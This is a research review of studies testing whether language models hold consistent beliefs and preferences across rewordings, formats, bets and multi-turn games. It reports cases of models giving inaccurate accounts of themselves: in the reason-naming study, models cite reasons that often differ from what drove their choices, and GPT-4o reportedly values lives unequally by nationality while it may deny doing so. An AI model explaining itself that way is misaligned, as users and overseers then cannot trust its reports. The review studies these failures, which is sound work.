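noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the spread of a model's answers when the same prompt is repeated, σ_prompt is the spread across 30 versions of the prompt, and σ_culture is the spread between the models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42%).

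This ratio measures whether the survey can distinguish between models, not whether each model has a steady opinion. If all the models nearly agreed on a question, the ratio could be high even though none of them varied much. The ratio can also be low when a model's answers do vary. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers about whether homosexuality is justifiable had a standard deviation of 1.23 points on a ten-point scale across wordings, but the median ratio for that question was only 0.57 because the models differed widely from one another.

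The prompts also told the model to answer as an "average human being", a "typical person" or a "world citizen", in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. A world citizen and a typical person might well differ on national pride, one of the ten topics, so some of the variation may be a sensible response to a different question. None of the prompts asked for the model's own opinion.

Answer format can matter as much as wording. Röttger and colleagues, cited in Nair and Wang's *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), found that models answered political questions differently in multiple-choice and open formats. One reason may be that a forced choice produces a verdict the model would not otherwise give. In *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed neutral in 84% of its replies on average when told to pick a side on general principles, though it did choose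 in concrete scenarios. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares forced choices with a format that also allows "equal preference" and "depends", which separates a lack of preference from a weak one.

Nair and Wang compared short and long answers from open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In the short format, a model chose between two actions in an everyday dilemma, such as whether someone should reveal a health condition. The researchers inferred the values the model favoured from many such choices. In the long format, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of importance, and they treated the values in the earliest arguments as the ones it preferred.

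The two rankings of values correlated only weakly, but the formats may not measure the same thing, since someone could decide in favour of honesty and still begin an essay with a point about privacy. Comparing long answers with one another avoids this problem. On the everyday dilemmas, the rankings from 10 and 20 arguments were fairly similar, while those from 5 arguments matched them less well.

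### Preferences

The simplest way to restate a choice is to swap the order of the options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) did this for three kinds of choice and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one option was plainly better. It happened in 14% of comparisons that involved a trade-off and in 42% of comparisons between options of nearly equal value.

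A steady preference combined with a steady order bias would produce this pattern. Suppose the model's preference adds d to the log-odds of choosing option A, and coming first adds b to an option's log-odds, whichever option it is. The log-odds of choosing A are then d + b when it comes first and d − b when it comes second. If b is larger than d, the model tends to pick whichever option comes first. Averaging the two log-odds cancels b and leaves d. The average size of d was 6.1 for the plainly better options, 4.2 for the trade-offs and 1.8 for the near-ties.

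In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave three language models 240 choices between pairs of hotel rooms, then fitted a statistical model to the results to estimate preferences in money. If a harbour view raises the odds of choosing a room as much as a HK$264 discount does, the implied willingness to pay for the view is HK$264.

| Model | Harbour view, original order | Harbour view, rooms swapped | Spread across paraphrases |
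|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HK$264 | HK$241 | Smallest |
| GPT-4o | HK$116 | HK$365 | Wider |
| Llama 3.3 70B | HK$511 | HK$193 | Widest, with some negative values |

Part of the spread comes from how the estimates are calculated. Each estimate divides a feature's effect by the effect of price, and price affected Llama's choices much less than Gemini's. Dividing by a small and uncertain number magnifies small changes in behaviour.

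Longer descriptions of a feature also raised willingness to pay for it. When the researchers shortened the description of the hotel's club to say only that the guest had access, willingness to pay for it fell by almost half in all three models. They treat this as a framing effect, but the longer version mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails, which gave a reader more reason to want access.

The direction of a preference seems more stable than its size. *PriceBench* (2026) tested six models as booking agents and varied the data format, attribute order, client description, and whether the model reasoned before answering. Wherever the effects could be estimated, no model switched between favouring price and favouring quality. Translation had a larger effect in some older models. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), GPT-4 chose a larger, later reward 29% of the time in Malay and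 4.9% of the time in Russian.

#### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those their choices reveal. Gu and colleagues asked models 23 general questions, each worded ten ways, and then gave them concrete scenarios in which each option followed one of two principles. On average, the probability of following a principle differed by 0.371 between the general questions and the scenarios for GPT-4.1, and by 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

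Not all of these differences are contradictions. In one example, the GPT model agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a car into one pedestrian to save five, but not into two. Its general answer did not cover the case of two deaths. The model's choices of partner are harder to reconcile. It preferred the more attractive partner when it played Peter and the better-paid one when it played Kate, although Peter and Kate had the same looks and income.

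Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what three Claude models said they wanted to discuss with what they later chose to read. They asked each model about its interests 100 times in each of three wordings. In separate sessions, the model could explore four virtual rooms, one of which held messages on those topics. Of the messages Claude Sonnet 4 read, 54.7% came from that room. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the figure was 26%, about what random choice would give.

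The researchers then added costs and rewards. Claude Opus 4 still read most in its preferred room when entry cost 20 coins, compared with 2 for a room of hostile messages. When the hostile room paid the most, both Sonnet models read more there instead. Each condition had only ten sessions, and the models sometimes misunderstood the coins or got stuck in loops. But the models could not have copied their stated interests from the context, so the match between those interests and what Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 chose to read is some evidence of a disposition that persists between conversations.

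#### Choosing and pricing

Reusens and colleagues inferred prices from choices, so their study could not reveal a conflict between choosing and pricing. No published experiment seems to have given a language model the test Lichtenstein and Slovic gave their students, in which the same subject chooses between two bets and also prices each one.

*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) suggests how to design a behavioural test. Its human subjects mostly chose low-risk lotteries over high-risk ones, but on average put a higher value on the high-risk ones. The paper's results contradicted theories that attribute such reversals to noise and predict that the option most people choose will also have the higher median valuation.

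An experimenter could ask a model to choose between the two bets 100 times and to price each bet 100 times, with every question in a fresh conversation. If the model chose the safer bet 80 times but gave the long shot a higher median price, random error around a single value for each bet would not explain the results well. The experimenter would still need to model the errors in each task. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) sets out a theory for doing this with any two options, and cautions in a related case that comparing choice proportions alone may not be appropriate.

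### Separating the causes of disagreement

| Possible cause | Control | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Repeat each wording many times | Repeats of one wording disagree as often as different wordings do |
| Order bias | Use both orders and average them | The disagreement disappears |
| Misread question | Have the model restate each wording | Answers differ mainly where the restatements differ |
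| A different question | Have people check that the wordings are equivalent | The checkers see a good reason for the answers to differ |
| No single estimate | Apply all the controls above | The usual answer still depends on the wording |

Sampling noise is the easiest source of disagreement to measure. Faghih and colleagues had four models answer seven wordings of each question, five times per wording. In 11 of 12 comparisons, answers disagreed more often across different wordings than across repeats of the same wording. On questions about misconceptions, for example, Qwen 3 8B's answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time across repeats and 17.2% across different wordings. Turning sampling off removes most of this noise, but repeated runs still disagreed in up to 4.9% of cases.

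*Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variance in scores into parts due to the question, the wording and the run. Separating the last two requires running each wording more than once. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 90% of the time in one wording and 50% of the time in another. The total variance of its scores is 0.21, of which 0.04 comes from the wording and 0.17 from random variation between runs. An experimenter who collected only one answer per wording could not tell these apart and might attribute all 0.21 to the wording.

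Misreading is harder to isolate. Faghih and colleagues had models paraphrase each question about an obscure fact several times before answering it, and six of the seven models then answered more questions correctly. The gains were small, and the models also declined to answer less often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so the extra correct answers may come from more guessing. The experiment measured accuracy, not whether answers to different wordings became more consistent.

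*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to keep the same task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method, so that no variant asks a different question. By this standard, many comparisons of short answers with long ones, or of forced-choice answers with open-ended ones, are not paraphrase tests. They can still show that procedure invariance fails if both formats are supposed to measure the same belief.

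Disagreement that remains after these controls suggests that no single estimate explains the answers. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model could have one estimate but report it with a systematic bias that depends on the wording. Fitting statistical models to many answers can test for such a bias.

### Inconsistent reports and consistent calculations

A model can have a stored estimate and still give inconsistent answers. Suppose it has stored a 55% chance that a bill will pass. If someone asks for a percentage, it answers 55% every time. If someone asks whether the bill will pass, it might answer yes 55% of the time, and two answers would agree only 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²). A test that recorded only yes and no would make the model look as if it had no stored estimate. Testers therefore have a reason to ask for probabilities, or read them from the model's output distribution,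 when an estimate may be near 50%.

A model can give consistent answers without having stored them, since an answer it constructs at query time can also stay the same when the question is reworded. The rule that Elazar and colleagues used for comparison was perfectly consistent without any information about the subject. Earlier replies in the context can also make answers agree, which is why Gu and colleagues started a new conversation for each prompt.

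The hotel study gives a clearer case of consistent answers that a model must have constructed. Reusens and colleagues paired rooms at random from 480 combinations of features, so the model is very unlikely to have stored an answer for any particular pair. Yet a simple formula based on those features accounted for Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices very well. The model may have stored weights for features such as a view or a lower price, but it had to combine them to make each choice. Even these weights depended on the context. When the prompt described the user as a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time.

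## Statistical models: one estimate behind many answers

The formula in the hotel study predicted a language model's choices from a few weights. Researchers can test beliefs in a similar way. If a language model has one estimate of how likely something is, that estimate should predict its answers to many different questions about it. For example, someone who puts the chance of rain at 25% may call rain unlikely and still pack an umbrella. Researchers can use a statistical model to test whether both responses follow from the same estimate, which a paraphrase score can't do because it only counts matching answers.

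Smolin and Wilder fitted a statistical model of this kind to the answers of nine language models. They call the number a latent belief because they infer it from the answers and cannot observe it directly.

### Sixteen questions about each case

The study has three domains with 500 cases in each:

- profiles of patients from a US health survey, where the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease
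- transcripts of unfinished games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown is whether one particular player is
- descriptions of social science experiments, where the unknown is whether the average outcome was higher in condition A than in condition B

Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Three required an estimate, one as a numerical probability, one as a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as the range that contained the probability. The other 13 required a decision. One of these was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 gave the terms of the decision as a threshold (e.g. screen if the probability of disease is at least 20%), a comparison of errors (e.g. missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one), or a bet (e.g. gain 4 points if the patient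 is sick and lose 1 point otherwise).

These three versions are equivalent for anyone who maximizes the expected result. With a probability p of disease, a bet that gains r points or loses 1 has an expected gain of pr − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used four values of r. Someone who puts the probability at 25% should respond as follows:

| Points gained if sick | Threshold | Expected gain at 25% | Decision |
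|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | −0.25 | Decline |
| 4 | 20% | +0.25 | Accept |
| 9 | 10% | +1.50 | Accept |
| 19 | 5% | +4.00 | Accept |

So a model that declines one of these bets and accepts the other three is consistent, and its answers imply an estimate between 20% and 33.3%.

### From one number to sixteen answers

Let z be the latent belief about one case, a number between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision j, Smolin and Wilder assume that

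logit Pr(yes) = α_j + β_j × logit(z)

where logit(z) is the log-odds, ln(z / (1 − z)). Each prompt has its own α and β, which are the same for all cases, so z is the only thing that varies from one patient to the next. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −α_j / β_j, and this value of z is its effective threshold. The size of β determines how sharply its answers change around that threshold. If the threshold is 20% and β is 4, a model with a belief of 25% says yes 76% of the time, and with a belief of 10% it says yes 4% of the time. If β is 1, the figures are 57% and 31%, which is much closer to guessing.

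They assume that the numerical probability the model reports follows a Beta distribution with parameters zφ and (1 − z)φ. The average report is then z, and a larger φ means less scatter around it. With z = 0.25 and φ = 20, reports have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. This assumption also puts z on the scale of a probability.

The equations have to be this simple for the test to mean much, because a single real number could encode any 16 answers in its digits if the decoding rules were complicated enough. Smolin and Wilder therefore require β to be positive, so that a higher belief always makes a yes more likely. They also tried one version with flexible curves and another with two latent numbers per case, but neither predicted answers noticeably better in any domain.

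### Predicting the answers left out

For each model and domain, Smolin and Wilder estimated α, β and φ on one set of cases and tested the predictions on others. In the test cases, they inferred z from the three probability reports alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then did the reverse, predicting the reports from the decisions.

They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the latent belief accounted for 60–90% of the variance in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower.

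A fitted model could do well on this test by learning habits specific to each prompt, such as a general reluctance to bet. In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder left a whole framing, a whole domain, or both out of the fitting data. To predict decisions about bets, for instance, they fitted the equations only to decisions with stated thresholds or stated costs, then put in the threshold implied by each bet's odds. Predictions for the most capable language models were still accurate, explaining roughly 60–80% of the variance, but predictions for weaker models were much less accurate than in the easier test.

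In the best models, one stated probability captured over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together, measured as concordance above the chance level of 0.5. For example, if the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the stated probability would capture 0.37/0.40, or about 92%. In weaker models, the stated probability reflected the model's belief less accurately, and that belief was less closely related to the model's decisions.

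Framing effects also remained in the weaker models, which often needed a higher belief to accept a bet than to take an equivalent decision with a stated threshold. Suppose such a model has a belief of 25% but an effective threshold of 30% for a bet with a nominal threshold of 20%. It will report 25% and usually decline the bet. Someone comparing only those two answers would conclude that the model has no single estimate, although both come from the same z through a biased rule. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could also explain a reluctance to bet. The framing effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they show.

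### Why a good fit does not show storage

One patient in the study is a 70-year-old man with a body mass index of 24.4 who consumes an estimated 2,373.5 milligrams of sodium a day. A model is very unlikely to have stored his risk of kidney disease during training. The prompts also placed the question before the patient's profile and included an instruction to reason before answering, so the model almost certainly constructed its answers at query time.

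The latent belief fits them well anyway, because it measures how consistently a model gets from a case to its answers. That estimate might not represent a risk. If all 16 answers depended only on the patient's age, a single z would still predict them, but z would be the patient's age on a different scale.

The fit is evidence that answers don't depend on wording, at least for the strongest models and these kinds of questions. Like a rewording test, it can't show whether a model stored an answer or assembled it when asked.

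### The same model with different reasoning

Because of sampling, a model can reason differently about the same patient each time it is asked. To find out how much this matters, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, each write out their reasoning five separate times for each of 30 cases per domain. The prompt asked how likely the event was but did not ask for a number. They then asked for a numerical probability five times after each piece of reasoning, continuing from the same reasoning each time. This gave 25 numbers per case and 750 per model in each domain.

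About half of the variance in the numbers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If the 25 numbers for one patient had a standard deviation of 10 points (a variance of 100), about 50 would come from differences in the reasoning and about 50 from sampling after the reasoning was written.

In a related experiment, the same two models wrote 20 pieces of reasoning per case and answered all 16 prompts after each one. Answers predicted each other better when they followed the same piece of reasoning, in some cases much better. Answers given after different pieces usually still predicted each other to some extent.

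"The model's belief" can refer to the weights or to an instance, meaning the weights together with one particular context. The weights are the same in every branch and make some estimates for a patient more likely than others, but two instances of the same model can arrive at different estimates. Similarly, the answers of Zaller and Feldman's survey respondents depended on which considerations came to mind. Asking a model once, after it has reasoned, measures the instance, so learning what the weights contribute requires answers from many fresh conversations.

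The reasoning may have had this effect by drawing attention to different facts about the patient, or by including a verdict such as "fairly unlikely", which the model then translated into a number. If it included a verdict, the later answers would agree for the same reason that people's prices for unpleasant sounds agreed with the first price they gave. The experiment does not separate these possibilities. Timing tests are better suited to finding where in the reasoning an answer settles. Neither of the two models is among the strongest in the study, so the share of variance could be different in the strongest models.

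### Probabilities that break the rules

Several other studies have found that models' probabilities are incoherent, which seems to contradict these results. But many of them test whether a model's probabilities for different events are consistent with each other, which is a different property.

One rule they test is the law of total probability. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of heart disease. It also gives him a 50% chance if he smokes, a 10% chance if he does not, and a 20% chance of being a smoker. The last three numbers imply an overall chance of 18% (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10%), which conflicts with the 30%.

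Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, applied this rule to medical cases. The models' probabilities usually violated it by much more than those of a simple statistical predictor trained on the true rates, and no model was consistently better than the rest. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* reports similar failures in estimates about populations. Adding up a model's estimates for subgroups gave a more accurate total than asking for the total directly. The models apparently had information about the subgroups that they did not fully use when asked for the total. Their direct answers were therefore not built from the subgroup estimates they would have given if asked.

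Other studies test how models revise probabilities when they get new evidence. Under Bayes' theorem, the odds after the evidence should equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A patient with a 25% chance of disease has odds of 1 to 3. A test result that is three times as likely in sick patients as in healthy ones raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. If a model accepts the 25% and the factor of three but gives 40%, its update is not Bayesian.

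Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models' updates were from Bayesian ones for several ways of adding evidence. In some cases the updates were nearly Bayesian, and in others the models followed a learned heuristic. The heuristic often performed better on the task than the exact Bayesian calculation, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong. An incoherent set of answers can therefore contain a good estimate. In the example above, 40% could be closer to the truth than 50% if the model had overestimated how informative the test was.

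Coherence also depends on the setting. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that the probabilities models give in separate conversations often break basic rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 100%. Within one conversation, where a model can fit later answers to earlier ones, the stronger models were mostly coherent. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found that larger models update their probabilities more consistently with the theorem. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models' updates moved away from it as a game went on.

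None of this rules out a latent belief of the kind Smolin and Wilder looked for. They asked 16 questions about one event for each patient. A model could answer all 16 from a steady estimate of 30% and still have an equally steady but conflicting estimate for smokers. People's probability estimates often conflict in this way too, and few would conclude that people have no beliefs.

### Stated probabilities and actions

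Some studies challenge this more directly by comparing a model's statements with its decisions. Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether they would diagnose it, rule it out or decline to decide. They then tested two conditions that should hold for any roughly rational decision-maker who believes the stated probability, regardless of which mistakes that decision-maker considers worse.

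The stated probability should include all the information about the patient's condition that affects the model's decision. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 20% chance of heart disease. If 30% of those it diagnoses with the disease turn out to have it, compared with 15% of the others, its decisions reflect information that the stated probability left out. As the stated probability rises, the model should also move towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill.

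The researchers tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the information test, most by a small margin. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by 5–6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama. Decisions generally moved in the right direction, with only one clear exception among the combinations.

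A noisy report would fail the information test even if one estimate lay behind every answer. Suppose a model's latent belief is 20%, but sampling leads it to report 25% in one conversation, while in another it decides as someone with a belief of 20% would. The decision then contains some information that is missing from the report. Smolin and Wilder repeated a version of the test using the latent belief inferred from all 16 answers. For the most capable models, the information left over in the decisions was below 5% on their scale. This check somewhat favors the single-estimate explanation, because the answers used to infer the belief included the decisions being tested. The two papers share an author, Bryan Wilder, and the later one uses the conditions from the earlier one to choose its equations.

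Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found much larger gaps. They asked seven models about events on the forecasting site Metaculus, then offered them bets at the market's odds. No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its own confidence favoured, and the GPT models bet on the other side in most cases.

Such a bet requires comparing a belief with a price. If a model estimates an event's probability at 70% and the market puts it at 85%, the model should bet against the event, even though its own estimate makes the event likely. A model that bets on the event because it is likely has ignored the price. Most of the models could make this comparison for a fair coin, where the probability is obvious. With real events, they had to form an estimate and compare it with the price in the same reply.

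The direction of the models' bets was also fairly steady, correlating at about 0.9 when Pal and colleagues had them bet under two different goals. The models may have used one estimate and a consistently mistaken betting rule, or they may have followed a rule unrelated to their estimates, such as backing the market's favourite. Comparing a stated confidence with a bet does not separate these explanations, but fitting an equation with its own threshold for each kind of bet might.

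In one further test, models could look up the answer to a trivia question when unsure. In another, they had to respond to a user who said they were wrong. Models generally looked up more answers and gave way to the user more often when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate. Across all the tests, a model's consistency had an average correlation of just 0.17 with its calibration, meaning how closely its stated confidence matched how often it was right.

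The two studies' betting results may differ partly because models have improved. Pal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and several small open models, and Smolin and Wilder's weaker models also had problems with bets. But the studies had no models in common and used different bets. Running the market bets on a model whose latent belief predicts its other decisions well would settle the question.

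### Utilities fitted to preferences

The same approach works for preferences, with a utility (a number for how much an outcome is worth to the chooser) in place of a degree of belief. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 models pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to say which they preferred, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions, with the outcomes in both orders, and fitted the equation

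P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time.

The equation fitted larger models better. Their preferences also rarely formed cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in under 1%. When asked to answer in their own words, for instance about which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility in just over 60% of questions.

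Mazeika and colleagues also used the utilities to calculate how much of one thing a model would trade for another. Their best-known result is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny valuing people differently by country if asked directly.

These exchange rates depend on how strongly a model prefers one outcome to another, and that is harder to measure than which outcome it prefers. The researchers assume that the utility of N lives is a × ln(N) + b. If a is 0.5 for both countries, a difference of 1.15 between their b values gives an exchange rate of 10 to 1, and a difference of 1.5 gives 20 to 1. A modest error in measuring the strength of a preference can therefore double the rate.

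Some evidence suggests that the strength of models' preferences is less stable than their order. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested choices between investments and found that models ranked them consistently. But adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly a model preferred one of those two. This conflicts with the assumption in a fitted utility that each outcome's value doesn't depend on the other options. Mazeika and colleagues showed outcomes only in pairs, so their method could not detect the problem. Their format also did not let a model say that it had no preference between the lives of people of different nationalities.

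Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested whether measured preferences predict behaviour in other settings. They asked models to play characters with different priorities, estimated preferences from 15 standard questionnaires and tasks, and then had the models play three games that set private gain against the good of the group or the environment. These preferences did not consistently predict play in the games. Preferences estimated from one game helped somewhat to predict play in the others, once the researchers allowed for mistakes such as planning only one step ahead. Since the models were playing assigned characters, the results are better evidence of how stably they carry out a described preference than of any preference of their own.

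### The reason a model names and the one that fits

Fitted weights also let researchers check a model's explanations. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four small models, each with and without extended reasoning, choose between two options described by four attributes. In one version, the options were drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, adherence and durability. The models also had to name the attribute that mattered most to each choice.

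The researchers used 400 such problems to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute. They then multiplied each weight by the difference between the two options on that attribute to find which attribute contributed most to a choice. Suppose a model gives efficacy a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1.5. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 2 and safety contributes 3. Safety is then the main reason for choosing A, even though efficacy has the larger weight.

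On new problems, the fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, but the attribute that a model named had the largest fitted contribution only 61.0% of the time. In some of the mismatches, two attributes contributed almost equally. Mismatches occurred in 11% of cases in the quarter with the clearest leading attribute, compared with 42% in the quarter with the least clear one. The models were not naming attributes at random, since when the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases.

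The fitted weights are approximate, so in a mismatch the model could be right about its reason and the weights wrong. Freedman and Toni tested this in 314 mismatched cases by removing one attribute at a time from the description. Removing the attribute the weights identified changed the choice in 59% of cases, and removing the one the model named changed it in 36%. The weights were therefore the better guide to what the choice depended on, though the named attribute often mattered too. The answer format may have contributed to the mismatches, because models had to write the choice before the reason. A model that answers without reasoning first may then work out a plausible reason for the choice it can read in its context.

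## Timing tests: is an answer settled before it is written?

Smolin and Wilder had models answer repeatedly after one piece of reasoning. The answers partly depended on that reasoning, but the experiment could not show where in the text each answer had settled. Timing tests look for that point, called commitment, after which the model's eventual answer stays the same even if the model has not written it yet.

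These tests concern choices and conclusions made within a single conversation, such as picking a secret number or judging a new sum. A model that cannot keep a secret number may still have a stored answer, learned in training, to the question of who owns Beats Music.

### Thinking of an object in Twenty Questions

In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with up to twenty yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a chatbot answering the questions produces each answer to fit the earlier ones, without first picking an object as a person would. The set of objects that fit all the answers shrinks as the game goes on.

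One suggested test uses a guessing game in which the model is supposed to pick an object and answer questions about it. The player gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply. If the model had picked a violin at the start, it should name the violin again, but it sometimes names a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well.

*Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which describes a classroom version of the game, compares this to the physicist John Wheeler's "surprise" version. In Wheeler's game, the players secretly agree not to choose a word, and each can give any reply as long as some word fits all the replies so far.

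### Why an unwritten choice cannot differ between identical runs

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) makes the argument more precise. A user tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and to reply only "DONE". If a hundred people type exactly this instruction and all get that reply, all hundred games are then in the same state, because activations depend only on the weights and the tokens so far.

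If the model later names 7 in one game and 3 in another, the difference arose when the software sampled the final reply. An earlier choice cannot explain it, because the games were still identical when that choice would have been made.

The argument does not rule out that a model makes the same choice in every run. It might settle on 7 whenever it processes this instruction, and its activations could then contain the 7 by the time it writes "DONE". In that case, it should name 7 in nearly all of the hundred games.

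It also applies only to choices that the model has not written anywhere in its context. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a model could record its object in a hidden monologue. This helps only if the software keeps the monologue in later turns. Kocakir and Ugurdag report that many services discard hidden reasoning after each turn, while newer Claude models keep it by default.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for games with a secret. In Hangman, the host picks a word and a player guesses its letters. Suppose the board shows "_ a _ e", the word could be "cake" or "game", and the player guesses K. The host should fill in the K if the word is "cake" and reject the guess if it is "game". A host that sees only the conversation has the same probability of giving each reply in both cases, so it cannot be sure of giving the right one.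 It can guarantee replies that match a word fixed in advance only if the conversation reveals that word.

### Asking about a secret number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models for "latent state persistence", the ability to keep a value over several turns without writing it down. In one game, they told a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. After the model acknowledged this, they asked whether the number was 1. In separate conversations they asked about 2, 3 and so on, 200 times for each number.

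If a model picks a number and honestly answers whether it picked each possible number, the shares of "yes" answers across those numbers must add up to 100%. For example, a model that picks 7 in 60% of conversations and 3 in the other 40% will say "yes" 60% of the time when asked about 7, 40% of the time when asked about 3, and never when asked about any other number.

The sum was below 0.05 for 11 of the 17 models, because these models almost always answered no. A model that judged each guess separately would do the same, since a guess at a number from 1 to 10 is usually wrong. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.64, and the largest Llama 3.1 model scored 1.195.

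Two models had sums close to 1, the smallest Llama 3.1 model (0.98) and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (1.085). However, a model that always says yes to 7 and no to every other number would also have a sum of exactly 1, without having chosen a number. GPT-4o came close to this when sampling strongly favoured the likeliest tokens. It said yes to 7 in 89.5% of conversations and to 6 in 8.5%, and its sum was 0.985.

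GPT-4o's results across different ranges are further evidence that it had not picked a number. A model that had picked one would have a sum of 1 for any range, but GPT-4o's sum was 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3 and 0.08 for numbers from 1 to 20. A low sum is not conclusive on its own, because a model could have picked a number and still tend not to confirm it.

Huang and colleagues also told two models to think of an object, then asked them to compare it with others, for example whether it was heavier than an elephant. A game ended when the answers contradicted each other or after 250 questions. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o finished 13.5% of its games without a contradiction.

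Two changes to the set-up help explain the failures. The researchers gave GPT-4o the correct rankings of objects by properties such as weight and size, told it at every step which object it was supposed to have in mind, or did both.

| What GPT-4o received | Average questions before a contradiction | Games with no contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Only the instruction to think of an object | 75 | 13.5% |
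| The rankings | 55 | 3% |
| The object, at every step | 68 | 21% |
| The rankings and the object | 88 | 27.5% |

GPT-4o contradicted itself in 72.5% of games even when it had both the object and the rankings. Mistakes in comparing objects are therefore enough to cause contradictions in most games, which makes the object game weaker evidence than the number game. Huang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the main problem is keeping the object in mind.

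In a third task, based on a magic trick, the model had to think of four numbers, then follow instructions to copy, rearrange, set aside and remove some of them. Whatever the starting numbers, the last one left always equals the one set aside. Without written reasoning, no model gave matching numbers more than 26% of the time, and most did so less than 6% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before answering, succeeded in all 150 trials.

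DeepSeek-R1 could have succeeded without choosing its numbers at the start. When the final question arrives, a reasoning model can pick four numbers and work through the whole trick in its reasoning. Huang and colleagues call this a bypass, since the written tokens serve as the model's memory.

### Putting the choice in the context

Shkolnikov tested whether models fail these games because they cannot keep a secret or because they never had one. The test gave two recent open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly. When the user later asked for the choice, the answers covered all ten options.

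The models could reliably keep a secret choice if it was in their context. In another version of the test, the context stated that the choice was option 8, and the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When asked for the value behind the option instead of its number, both models were right in all 160 cases. They also followed a choice of their own about 99% of the time once it had been sampled and was part of the conversation.

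Shkolnikov uses the term *deferred commitment* for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice already existed. In an earlier study, Luo and colleagues asked for the secret in separate branches from several points in a guessing game, and interpreted changes in the answers as changes in the model's belief. Shkolnikov found similar changes in models with no established choice. In one example, the answers were 3, 7, 1 and then 8. The changes almost disappeared when the context contained a choice.

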